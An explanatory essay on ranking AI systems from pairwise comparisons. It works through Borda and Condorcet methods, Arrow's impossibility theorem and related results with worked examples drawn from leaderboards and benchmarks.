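# Ranking AI Systems from Pairwise Comparisons: Borda, Condorcet Methods, Arrow's Theorem, Noise and Ties

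## From evaluation results to a table of comparisons

An AI leaderboard ranks AI systems, most often language models, from best to worst. Many leaderboards are based on comparisons of two systems at a time. Either a person reads two answers and picks one, or two systems attempt the same task and one scores higher. The procedure that turns thousands of these results into one ranking is a voting rule. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have studied such rules since the eighteenth century, in a field now called social choice theory.

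The choice of rule can change a ranking a lot. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) re-ranked the 30 entries on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding datasets, using the same published results but several voting rules instead of the usual average score. The human baseline, meaning the score people had reached on the same tasks, moved up by as many as 13 places.

### Who casts the votes

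A system is an item to be ranked, and a voter is anything that supplies a preference between systems. A voter can be a person, a language model, a task, a prompt or a metric, and the meaning of the final ranking depends on which of these the evaluator chooses.

Arena, a website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, uses its visitors as judges. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, describes how a visitor types a question, two anonymous language models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. Visitors can also call a tie or reject both answers, according to LMArena, as the company was then called. A good deal of money now depends on these votes. In June 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had reached $100 million in annualized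 revenue from evaluations it sells to AI laboratories and other businesses.

A ranking from such votes measures how much visitors like the systems' answers to their own questions. It measures correctness only indirectly, because visitors often ask questions whose answers they don't know. No visitor ranks all the systems, and the votes between systems A and B come from different visitors, asking different questions, than the votes between B and C.

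Developers collect the same kind of judgement to train language models. Annotators choose between two responses, and the developers fit a scoring function to the choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this practice treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy measurements of a single truth. That seems reasonable when annotators disagree about an arithmetic problem, but when they disagree about how blunt or cautious an answer should be, more votes will not reveal a right answer. The ranking is then a compromise between groups who want different things.

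A language model can take the visitor's place. The evaluator gives this "LLM judge" a question, two answers and instructions about what makes an answer good, and asks it to choose the better answer. LLM judges are cheap enough to compare every pair of systems on every prompt, which human votes rarely cover. The ranking then shows how well the systems satisfy that judge under those instructions. A thousand verdicts from one judge are closer to one voter's opinions on a thousand questions than to the opinions of a thousand voters, so if the judge prefers longer answers, or whichever answer comes first, collecting more verdicts does not remove that bias.

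An evaluator who already has test scores can compare systems without a judge of style or taste. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat each task in a benchmark as a voter and the systems as candidates. When two systems are compared, the one that scores higher on a task gets that task's vote. HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, compares systems this way, by how often one ranks above the other. The resulting order reflects how widely a system leads across the benchmark, and the order therefore depends on which tasks the benchmark's designers chose. Rofin and colleagues illustrate the problem with seven voters, divided into one group of three and two groups of two. If each voter has one vote, the group of three has more influence than either of the others. To make the groups count equally, an evaluator can give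 each voter a weight of one third in the larger group and one half in the smaller groups. Alternatively, the evaluator can rank the systems within each group and then combine the three rankings.

An evaluator can also treat each prompt, rather than each task, as a voter. In a benchmark with 1,000 arithmetic prompts and 100 translation prompts, arithmetic then gets ten times as many votes as translation, whereas the two would count equally if tasks were the voters. Using prompts makes sense if the evaluator expects future prompts to resemble those in the test, in roughly the same mixture. It works less well when graders mark answers only right or wrong, because two strong systems will tie on most prompts.

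Metrics can vote too. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, use HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and let accuracy, response time and response length each rank the systems. On the subject of formal logic, three older language models had these scores:

| System | Accuracy (higher is better) | Time in seconds (lower is better) | Length in bytes (lower is better) |
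|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

When metrics are the voters, a higher rank means that a system is better on more of the qualities somebody listed. Each quality gets one vote, however little a user may care about it.

### From scores to rankings

The formal logic scores can't be sensibly averaged because they measure accuracy, seconds and bytes. Ranking the three systems on each metric makes the metrics comparable, but it discards the sizes of the differences. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two of the three metrics by saving 0.08 seconds and 0.17 bytes, while GPT-4's lead of 25 percentage points in accuracy counts as only one vote. Few people who need help with formal logic would give up that much accuracy for such small savings.

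According to Rofin and colleagues, averaging assumes that a score measures a real quantity of merit, that merit on one task is comparable with merit on another, and that a good result on one task can make up for a bad result on another. The second assumption can fail even when every task reports accuracy. Suppose systems range from 20% to 90% on one task and from 80% to 82% on another. The first task will almost always determine which of two systems has the higher average. Zhang and Hardt add that tasks differ in how hard a point is to gain, so averaging rewards developers for improving where improvement is easy.

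Rankings are the safer input when tasks use different units, or when the spread of scores comes from arbitrary choices in the test's design. They are harder to defend when all the tasks report the same quantity and a user would notice the gaps between scores.

A plain count of wins also discards information from human votes. In the comparison tool that NVIDIA documents, annotators choose among five options, from "strongly prefer A" through a tie to "strongly prefer B". A strong preference and a mild one each count as one win.

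### Two examples

Suppose an evaluator has three systems, A, B and C, and five prompts, and a grader puts the three answers to each prompt in order. The prompts are the voters. The full list of every voter's ranking is the profile, which for Example 1 looks like this:

| Example 1: number of prompts | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

To turn the profile into a comparison table, the evaluator counts the wins for each side and any ties for each pair of systems. A system's margin over another is its wins minus its losses against that system.

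| Example 1: pair | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | Margin of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| A against C | 3 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| B against C | 5 | 0 | 0 | +5 |

Keeping only the signs of the margins gives the majority relation, in which one system beats another if it wins more of their comparisons than it loses. In Example 1, A beats both B and C, and B beats C. A system that beats every other is a Condorcet winner, and there can be at most one. Here it is A, although A comes last on two of the five prompts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses a weaker definition, under which a Condorcet winner "beats, or at least ties with" every other alternative, so two systems that tie with each other can both qualify.

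Example 2 has nine prompts. Its rankings follow an illustration by Zhang and Hardt, who use nine tasks.

| Example 2: number of prompts | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

| Example 2: pair | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | Margin of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 6 | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| B against C | 7 | 2 | 0 | +5 |
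| C against A | 5 | 4 | 0 | +1 |

Here A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Such a loop in the majority relation is called a cycle. Example 2 has no Condorcet winner, since every system loses to one of the others. Each individual ranking is a consistent order from first to third, but the majorities form a cycle because each is made up of a different set of prompts. The groups of four and two put A above B, the groups of four and three put B above C, and the groups of three and two put C above A. Any ranking of the three systems from first to last must contradict at least one of these majorities.

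Cycles also occur in real evaluation data, including the formal logic scores. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues searched HELM's MMLU results for such cycles, using triples of accuracy and efficiency metrics, and found them in 51 of the 57 subjects. A subject counts if it has at least one cycle, so this does not mean that most comparisons of systems are part of a cycle. Each comparison also uses only three metrics, which measure very different things, so a single metric can change which system wins.

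### What the comparison table leaves out

Different profiles can produce the same comparison table. The two examples happen to be small enough that a reader could work out the profiles from their tables, knowing that every prompt ranked all three systems without ties. But suppose three prompts rank systems X, Y and Z. In one profile, two prompts give the order X, Y, Z and the third gives Z, Y, X. In another, the prompts give X, Y, Z; Y, X, Z; and Z, X, Y. In both profiles, X beats Y, X beats Z and Y beats Z, each by 2–1. Yet X has two first places and Y has none in the first profile, while each system has one in the second. A rule that counts first places therefore needs the profile. Many other rules need only the pairwise results, and social choice theorists call these "C2 rules", as Halpern and colleagues note.

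The table also omits which voter produced each result. If A wins every coding prompt and B wins every translation prompt, and the test has equal numbers of both, the table shows a tie. A company choosing a coding assistant couldn't tell from the table that A is better at coding. Evaluators who have the individual records should keep them, even if their ranking rule doesn't use them. On a site like Arena, some of this information is never collected, because each visitor compares only two systems instead of ranking them all.

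Going from the table to the majority relation discards the margins. In Example 1, B's five wins out of five against C become one victory, the same as A's three out of five against B. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar loss in language model training, where developers often keep only the majority's choice between two responses and treat the minority's votes as noise. Fitting the usual statistical model to the full splits tends to favour responses with broad support across many comparisons. Taking majorities first changes the voting rule, because the same fitting then ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win.

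### Borda and Condorcet

Two mathematicians in the French Academy of Sciences, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, disagreed about whether margins should count. Borda's memoir appears in the Academy's volume for 1781, but according to Barnett's *The French Connection* (2021), he presented it in 1784 and Condorcet, the Academy's permanent secretary, arranged for its inclusion in the volume, which was still in preparation. Condorcet's own book followed in 1785. Both men objected to elections in which each voter names a single candidate, and wanted voters to rank all the candidates instead. In *On elections by ballot*, Borda imagines 21 electors who give eight votes to A, seven to B and six to C, so that A wins even though 13 of the 21 rank A last. To score the rankings, Borda gave each place on a ballot a fixed number of points, with equal steps between places, because he saw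 no reason to suppose that a voter considered the middle candidate closer to the top one than to the bottom one. He also showed that adding up each candidate's votes in all the two-way contests gives the same differences between candidates. Condorcet counted the votes in a two-way contest only to see who had won. He treated each result as evidence for a proposition such as "C is better than A", and he wanted the procedure most likely to reach a correct decision.

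Barnett describes an example with 81 voters that Condorcet used against Borda's method, without naming Borda. A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner, but B wins on Borda's points. B still wins under any other points that give more for a first place than a second, because B has 39 first places and 31 second places, A has 31 first and 39 second, and each comes last 11 times. The example can be used to support either candidate. A majority preferred A to B, though only by one vote, while B has more first places and the same number of last places.

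The same disagreement appears in Example 1, where a Condorcet rule puts A first and Borda's rule puts B first because B beats C on every prompt. A defender of Condorcet's approach would object that C should not affect the order of A and B, and that without C, A would have won by three prompts to two. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) formalizes this objection by requiring that the order of two systems depend only on how voters rank those two. Maskin (2020), in *Arrow's IIA Condition, May's Axioms, and the Borda Count*, calls the condition "unjustifiably stringent", partly because it makes a rule insensitive to how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. On this view, if a voter places several candidates between A and B, that is probably evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. This is plausible when the field of candidates is fixed. But on an AI leaderboard,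 the systems in between depend on what developers choose to release and evaluators choose to test, and ten variants of one system can sit between A and B without making the difference between A and B any larger.

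## What Arrow's theorem rules out and what it leaves open

An evaluator might want a rule that satisfies IIA, because the number of variants of a system ranked between A and B would then not affect how A and B are ranked against each other. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule satisfies IIA together with four other conditions that each look harmless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), earlier writers such as Borda and Condorcet had studied the properties of particular voting rules. Arrow instead started from the properties and asked which rules had them.

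### The five conditions

Arrow's theorem applies to a fixed list of at least three systems and a fixed, finite group of at least two voters. For each profile, a rule places one system above the other or ties them, for every pair of systems. According to the theorem, no rule meets all five of these conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
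| Universal domain | The rule gives a result for every possible profile | The majority relation, used only where it forms a ranking |
| Ordering | The result is complete (it covers every pair) and transitive (if X is at least as high as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as high as Z) | The majority relation |
| Weak Pareto | If every voter ranks X above Y, X finishes above Y | Alphabetical order |
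| IIA | If every voter orders X and Y the same way in two profiles, X and Y finish in the same order in both | Borda's rule |
| Non-dictatorship | No voter gets their way in every profile on every pair they don't rank as tied | The order on one chosen task |

Universal domain matters when an evaluator announces the rule before the results come in, because the rule must then produce a ranking for every profile that could occur. There are 13 ways to rank three systems, counting ties, so the five prompts of Example 1 could have produced 13⁵ = 371,293 different profiles.

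The ordering condition makes the result a leaderboard. Arrow later argued for it on the grounds that the outcome should not depend on the path taken to it. In Example 2, the outcome does depend on the path, so whoever draws up the schedule can pick the winner. If A meets B first and the winner meets C, C finishes on top. A finishes on top if B meets C first, and B does if C meets A first.

Weak Pareto requires little, since one strong system rarely beats another on every one of hundreds of prompts. It could still mislead if all the voters share a bias, for example if every LLM judge prefers the longer answer. Non-dictatorship also requires little, but an evaluator can violate it without noticing. If one task has more than half the total weight and the evaluator ranks systems by weighted majority, that task is a dictator, even though the other tasks still appear in the table.

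### Why the conditions conflict

A group of voters is decisive if, whenever all its members rank one system above another, the final ranking does too, however the other voters rank them. Weak Pareto makes the group of all voters decisive. The proof shows that any decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step leads to a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

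The proof begins by showing that a group of voters able to decide the order of one pair of systems can decide the order of every pair. Suppose that in some profile every member of a group G ranks A above B, everyone else ranks B above A, and A finishes above B. By IIA, A must finish above B in every profile where the voters split this way over A and B, wherever they rank the other systems.

Now take any profile in which the members of G rank A above C. The other voters can order A and C however they like. Build a second profile by leaving each voter's order of A and C alone and moving only B. Members of G get B between A and C, and everyone else gets B above both. In this second profile:

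1. A finishes above B, because G has A above B and everyone else has the reverse.
2. B finishes above C, by weak Pareto, because every voter has B above C.
3. A therefore finishes above C, by transitivity.

Each voter orders A and C the same way in both profiles, so by IIA A finishes above C in the original profile too. So if every member of G ranks A above C, A finishes above C however everyone else votes. The same argument works for C over B if we move A instead of B, placing it between C and B for members of G and below both for everyone else. Repeating these two moves with the systems in other roles covers every pair. A group that prevails on one pair when all other voters oppose it is therefore decisive on every pair.

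The remaining step shrinks the group. Split a decisive group G into two parts, G1 and G2, each with at least one voter, and consider this profile, which Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem*, call the standard Arrow array:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | C |
| G2 | C | A | B |
| Everyone else | B | C | A |

All of G ranks A above B, so A finishes above B. If A also finishes above C, then G1 has prevailed against everyone else, because only G1 ranks A above C. By the earlier argument, G1 is decisive. If A does not finish above C, then C is at least level with A and therefore above B. Only G2 ranks C above B, so G2 is decisive. In either case a smaller group is decisive, and we can repeat the argument with that group until one voter remains.

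Example 2 has this pattern, with four prompts as G1, two as G2 and three outside. If the six prompts that put A above B are decisive, then either the rankings from four prompts always override those from the other five, or the rankings from two always override those from the other seven. Majority voting makes neither group decisive, so it produces a cycle here.

IIA extends the power shown in this profile to every profile. Without it, a rule could put C above B here partly because of where the voters had placed A, and the result would imply nothing about any other profile.

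### Adding a system is a different test

IIA compares cases where the list of systems is the same but the voters' rankings differ. People who run leaderboards usually worry about what happens when a new system joins the list and the voters' rankings of the existing systems stay the same. Arrow himself seems to have confused the two. He illustrated IIA with a candidate who dies after the votes are in, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no voter's preferences change in that example.

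An example that Zhang and Hardt build on the nine rankings of Example 2 shows both effects. Under Borda's rule, A and B tie with 10 wins each. Adding a system D that ranks below B on all nine prompts but below A on only six breaks the tie. B now has 19 wins and A has 16, although the order of A and B is unchanged on every prompt. If D had instead come last on all nine prompts, A and B would have stayed tied with 19 wins each. The two cases with D have the same four systems and the same votes on A and B, but different final orders of A and B, so Borda's rule also violates IIA in Arrow's sense.

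A rule can satisfy IIA without keeping the order of existing systems fixed when a new one is added, and vice versa. Suppose an evaluator ranks systems by how often they beat ten fixed reference systems. Adding a system doesn't change the others' scores, but the order of A and B depends on how each does against the reference systems, so IIA fails. Conversely, a contrived rule could rank systems by their order on the first task when there are three systems and on the second task when there are four. This rule satisfies IIA for either number of systems, but adding a fourth can reverse the order of the original three.

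Zhang and Hardt combine the two demands when they restate Arrow's theorem for benchmarks. Their version of IIA compares any two lists of systems, even lists of different lengths. That is a sensible demand to make of a leaderboard, but it is stronger than Arrow's, so a rule that fails it may still satisfy his.

### Does a real benchmark need every profile?

One way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to drop universal domain, the assumption that any combination of rankings can occur. Gordienko and colleagues argue that benchmarks already fail to meet this assumption, because their metrics behave in systematic ways that exclude some combinations. For instance, HELM's "exact match" and "quasi-exact match" check the same answer in two ways, so it would be strange if they ranked systems in opposite orders. Gordienko and colleagues conclude that Arrow's theorem does not directly apply to turning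 a benchmark's results into a ranking.

The philosopher Susan Hurley made a similar point about moral criteria in 1985. A criterion ranks given options only one way, whereas a person can change their mind about which of two options is better. A metric likewise ranks fixed answers only one way. Zhang and Hardt instead get different profiles by keeping the tasks and changing the systems. Their theorem assumes that for any profile, some list of systems could produce it. They accept that this assumption fails when a benchmark's tasks are copies of one another, and they treat it as a matter of degree for ordinary benchmarks.

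Gordienko and colleagues are right about the theorem as Arrow stated it, but an impossibility needs far fewer profiles than universal domain provides. The proof above rearranged only three systems, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that proofs of this kind typically need every combination of rankings for only some three alternatives. To avoid the impossibility, the evaluator therefore has to rule out the profiles that produce it, not just some strange ones.

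Gordienko and colleagues examined 198,702 profiles from HELM, each combining a set of systems and a set of metrics on one of the 57 MMLU subjects. The majority relation was transitive in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings, so real metrics clearly agree more than chance would predict. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because about one profile in sixteen was not transitive and many of the metric sets contained several near-identical measures of accuracy.

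An evaluator who checks the results and finds no majority cycle can escape Arrow's impossibility, but knowing only that some profiles cannot occur is not enough. Certain patterns in voters' preferences guarantee a consistent majority ranking when the number of voters is odd. The best known is single-peakedness, where the systems can be arranged in a line so that each voter has one favourite and likes systems less the further they lie from it on either side. A new system added to the leaderboard may break such a pattern.

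### The theorem for a single profile

An evaluator with finished results might reply that only the actual profile matters, since the job is to rank the systems in it. IIA would then not apply, because it relates the rankings of two different profiles.

In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved that a version of the impossibility survives even so. They replaced IIA with neutrality. If the voters who prefer A to B are the same ones who prefer C to D, and likewise for the opposite preferences, then the final ranking must treat the two pairs alike. Feldman and Serrano give a small profile that shows the conflict:

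| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | C | A | B | D |
| 3 | B | C | D | A |

Voters 1 and 2 put A above both B and D, and voter 3 puts A below both. Neutrality means A must finish above both, below both or level with both. It can't be level with both, because B and D would then be level too, even though all three voters put B above D. If A finishes below both, voter 3 has overruled the other two.

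If A finishes above B, then C finishes either below A or at least level with it. In the first case, voter 1 has overruled the other two, because only voter 1 ranks A above C. In the second, C also finishes above B, which only voter 2 wanted. Some voter therefore always prevails alone against the other two. For more than two voters, Feldman and Serrano strengthen neutrality by adding that a group which wins on one pair must also win on any pair where it has at least as much support. Under that condition, the voter who prevailed alone must prevail on every pair.

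Borda's rule escapes Arrow's theorem by violating neutrality. Systems A, B, C and D have 5, 6, 6 and 1 wins, so A finishes below B and above D, although the same two voters preferred A to both B and D.

These theorems apply only when the profile contains enough disagreement of the right kind. If voter 3 had ranked the systems A, C, D, B, majority voting would have given the order A, C, B, D. Parks's version assumes enough variety to require, by his own count, at least 3ⁿ alternatives for n voters. Three voters would require 27 systems, and nine would require 19,683, which is more than any leaderboard is likely to list. Feldman and Serrano assume much less, since they require the standard Arrow array only within groups that are already decisive. A given benchmark may still fail to meet this weaker assumption, depending on its results.

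"Dictator" also has a weaker meaning in a single profile, where it refers to any voter whose preferences all appear in the final ranking. Majority voting in Example 1 ranks the systems A, B, C. Three of the five prompts have the same order, so each of them is technically a dictator, but this is harmless. The worrying case is the one in the table, where a single voter's preferences override everyone else's.

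The main objection to the single-profile theorems is to their neutrality condition. The economist Paul Samuelson imagined 100 chocolates and two hungry people. If it is better to take one chocolate from a person who has all 100 and give it to the other, then by repeated use of neutrality it is better to give the other person everything. The same happens with metrics if accuracy and speed are the only two voters. GPT-4 was 16 points more accurate than Qwen1.5 on formal logic and 0.17 seconds slower. An evaluator who ranks GPT-4 higher on this basis must, under neutrality, always favour the more accurate system, even if it is only a tenth of a point more accurate and takes an hour longer.

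Feldman and Serrano reply that any procedure that counts preferences without weighing their strength satisfies neutrality, and that majority voting is too important to dismiss lightly. This is a reasonable defence for interchangeable prompts. Samuelson's objection seems decisive when there are only a few dissimilar metrics, but an evaluator who accepts it must look at the sizes of the differences, which ranks don't contain.

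### Using scores instead of ranks

The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that having each voter give every alternative a numerical score is not enough to escape Arrow's result. Suppose each task acts as a voter and its scale is arbitrary, so that replacing every score *s* on task *i* with *aᵢs + bᵢ* would change no real information, where *aᵢ* is positive and both constants can differ between tasks. Then no rule satisfies the analogues of Arrow's five conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports.

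IIA allows the rule to use only the scores of A and B when it orders A and B. On any one task those are two numbers, say 80 and 70, and the evaluator can turn them into any other two numbers in the same order by choosing *aᵢ* and *bᵢ*. If no such change may affect how the rule orders A and B, the rule can use only which system scored higher on each task, and ranks already give that information.

Averaging requires only one kind of comparability between tasks. The factor *a* has to be the same for every task, so that a one-unit gain on one task is worth a one-unit gain on another. The constants *bᵢ* can differ, since adding ten points to every system's score on one task doesn't change the order of the averages.

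Tasks with different metrics rarely meet this requirement without adjustment. Suppose an evaluator scores the formal logic results by subtracting response time in seconds from accuracy. Qwen1.5 then beats GPT-4 by 0.17 to 0.16. If the evaluator measures the same response times in minutes, GPT-4 leads by 0.64 to 0.48.

A common remedy is to rescale each task so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. That makes the choice of unit irrelevant, but by Sen's theorem the resulting rule must break some other condition, and the one it breaks is IIA. Take these scores:

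| System | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 75 |
| C | 60 | 50 |

After rescaling, A has 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and B has 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so B leads. Adding a system that scores 60 on task 1 and 0 on task 2 triples the spread on task 2, which raises A's rescaled score there to 0.8 and puts A ahead by 1.8 to 1.5. The same reversal would happen without the new system if C had scored 0 instead of 50 on task 2, and that violates IIA proper.

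Fixed reference points avoid this. An evaluator could set 0 at the score from random guessing and 1 at the score of a human expert, whichever systems are on the list. The average then satisfies IIA, but only because the evaluator has decided that the distance from guessing to expertise is worth the same on every task. That judgement would be hard to defend when some tasks are scored by accuracy and others in seconds or bytes.

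Ranking systems by their worst result requires the evaluator to judge whether 60% on one task is better than 55% on another, but not how much better. Evaluators can also give systems grades such as "good" and "poor". With an odd number of graders, ranking systems by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Late in his life, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem does not cover this kind of voting.

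Grades have to mean roughly the same thing to every grader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if graders have different thresholds for "good", their grades may carry no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem then applies. Medians are also coarse. When graders mark answers only right or wrong, the median shows only whether a system got more than half of them right.

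### Settling for less than a full ranking

An evaluator can also keep IIA and publish something weaker than a ranking. The most cautious rule places one system above another only if every voter does. In Example 1, this rule places B above C but doesn't rank A against either. In Example 2, it doesn't rank any pair of systems.

Another possibility is to fill the gaps with ties, so that A ties with both B and C even though B is above C. Ties are then no longer transitive. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if a rule meets Arrow's other conditions and "above" is transitive but "tied" need not be, some group of voters prevails whenever its members all agree, and each member can block any result they disagree with. If the group contains all the voters, one odd prompt in a thousand is enough to stop a system from finishing above another. A smaller group produces fewer ties but ignores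 more of the prompts, and a group with only one member is a dictator.

An evaluator gives up less by publishing the majority relation itself, including any cycles. Readers can then see the result for every pair and where those results conflict. A buyer who needs only the best system may find a Condorcet winner even when the other systems form a cycle. But the evaluator gives up a rank number for every system, which is often what developers and journalists want most.

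### Giving up IIA

Most familiar voting rules for three or more candidates violate IIA, and so do most leaderboards. Borda's rule produces a complete and transitive ranking from every profile, respects unanimity and has no dictator. But its order of two systems can depend on a third, which is why B finishes ahead of A in Example 1.

Leaderboards that use a statistical model often make the same trade-off implicitly. The Bradley-Terry model gives each system a single strength and predicts the result of each comparison from the difference between two strengths. Halpern and colleagues show that, in the ideal case where the evaluator knows exactly what share of people prefer each item in every pair, fitting this model ranks the items by Borda score.

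Rules without IIA can invite manipulation. Take three voters with the rankings A, B, C, D; B, A, C, D; and B, A, C, D. Borda's rule puts B first, but if the voter who prefers A dishonestly moves B to last place, A wins. Borda is said to have answered this objection by saying that his scheme was meant for honest people. On an automatic benchmark, prompts or metrics produce the rankings, so there are no voters to be dishonest, but developers can still manipulate the result by choosing which systems to submit. Where people vote, changing the rule offers limited protection. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three candidates can win, every rule that always picks a single winner and has no dictator gives some voter a reason to vote dishonestly under some set of rankings.

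There is also a positive case for giving up IIA. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argues that the word "irrelevant" is misleading. In the 2000 US presidential election, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln didn't affect whether they preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, but IIA also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. A strong rival on a leaderboard is relevant in the same ordinary sense as Nader was.

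Evaluators can also choose how much of IIA to give up. Borda's rule lets other systems influence the order of A and B in any profile. Many Condorcet rules follow the majority relation when it forms a ranking, and let other systems influence that order only when there is a cycle.

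## Ranking by Borda count and mean win rate

Many leaderboards use Borda's rule under another name. Ranking systems by their average place, or by the share of comparisons they win, usually produces Borda's order.

### Positions, wins and win rates

Suppose we have a ranking of the same *m* systems, without ties, for each of *n* prompts. Borda's rule gives a system *m* − 1 points for each first place, *m* − 2 for each second place, and so on down to zero for last place. A system's Borda score is its total points across all prompts.

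An evaluator can also compute the Borda score by counting wins. On each prompt, a system in place *r* of *m* beats the *m* − *r* systems below it and gets *m* − *r* points for its position. Its Borda score over all prompts therefore equals its total wins over all other systems, so the comparison table is enough to compute it.

Each system takes part in *n*(*m* − 1) comparisons, and its mean win rate is its Borda score divided by that number, so both measures rank the systems in the same order. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) note in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that this match depends on strict rankings. It also depends on complete rankings, because a system that has faced only weak rivals can have a high win rate.

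*Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) uses a third version, the sum of a system's margins over its rivals. Wins and losses against each rival add up to *n*, so this sum is twice the Borda score minus *n*(*m* − 1), and the order is again the same. The two systems in each pair have opposite margins, so the sums total zero across all systems, and a positive sum means an above-average Borda score.

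For Example 1, where three prompts give the order A, B, C and two give B, C, A, the results are:

| System | Points by position | Wins over each rival | Borda score | Mean win rate | Sum of margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3×2 + 2×0 | 3 over B, 3 over C | 6 | 60% | +2 |
| B | 3×1 + 2×2 | 2 over A, 5 over C | 7 | 70% | +4 |
| C | 3×0 + 2×1 | 2 over A, 0 over B | 2 | 20% | −6 |

B ranks first, although A beats both B and C. If the evaluator removes C, A moves into first place, because its mean win rate stays at 60% while B's falls from 70% to 40%, even though none of B's answers has changed.

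The same reversal happens if C stays on the list but comes last on all five prompts. A then has 8 points and B has 7, although A and B keep their relative order on every prompt, so Borda's rule violates IIA here.

### Should A or B come first?

The case for B is that it comes first or second on every prompt and beats C on all five, while A comes last on two. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda score as the chance that an item beats a randomly drawn rival, which here is 70% for B and 60% for A. They explain that Borda's rule favours widely acceptable answers over answers that a narrow majority likes best. Critics usually object that bland answers then do better than distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

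The case for A is that it comes first on three of the five prompts, a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same profile, with five people ranking three colours. It argues that a language model trained on these people's preferences should return the majority's favourite, and it criticises standard training methods for behaving like Borda's rule and returning a different colour. A buyer choosing between A and B has a similar complaint, because A gives the better answer 60% of the time and C's answers don't change that.

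Which argument is better depends on how bad A's answers were on the two prompts where it came last. Suppose the grader had also marked the answers out of ten. If A got 8 on those prompts, where B got 9 and C got 8.5, A's answers were only slightly worse than the others, and A looks like the better choice. If A got 1, B is safer. The profile is the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only rankings must give the same result in both.

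### Young's four axioms

Peyton Young showed in 1974 that Borda's rule is the only way of choosing winners that satisfies four axioms, which Goto and Nakada restate for full rankings.

**Neutrality** means that if the systems swap names, they swap places in the ranking and nothing else changes. On a leaderboard, this prevents the rule from favouring a particular developer or breaking ties in favour of older systems. The single-profile theorems use the same name for a much stronger condition, which Borda's rule violates.

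**Reinforcement**, which Young called consistency, requires that if two sets of prompts, such as coding and mathematics, both rank A at least as high as B, the combined set must too. If either set ranks A strictly higher, the combined set must also rank A strictly higher. Borda's rule satisfies this because each system's score on the combined set is the sum of its scores on the two parts. A benchmark designer can therefore publish separate coding and mathematics leaderboards without the risk that A leads B on both but trails it overall.

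Condorcet rules lack this guarantee. Goto and Nakada cite a 1978 result by Young and Arthur Levenglick that no rule can satisfy this axiom and also put the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. We can see the conflict by adding six prompts to Example 1, two with each of the rankings A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C. The three systems are in symmetrical positions on the new prompts, each coming first, second and third twice, so a rule that treats all prompts and all systems alike must tie them.

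Reinforcement then requires A and B to be in the same order on all eleven prompts as in Example 1, where a Condorcet rule puts A first. But on all eleven prompts, B beats A by 6–5 and C by 7–4, so a Condorcet rule must put B first. Borda's rule puts B one point ahead of A both before and after the merger.

A defender of Condorcet's approach could reply that the new prompts were not a tie between A and B, since B did better on four of the six. That is fair if the buyer cares only about those two systems, but less convincing if the leaderboard has to rank all three, because C beat B and A beat C by the same 4–2 margin.

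**Faithfulness** requires that if there is only one prompt, the final ranking is that prompt's ranking. This mainly ensures that doing better counts in a system's favour.

**Cancellation** requires that if every pair of systems splits its comparisons evenly, all the systems tie. Suppose a coding prompt gives the order A, B, C and a translation prompt gives C, B, A. Every margin is zero, so cancellation requires a three-way tie. Counting first places would instead put B last. Cancellation seems reasonable for an overall ranking, but it hides that A and C are specialists and B is not.

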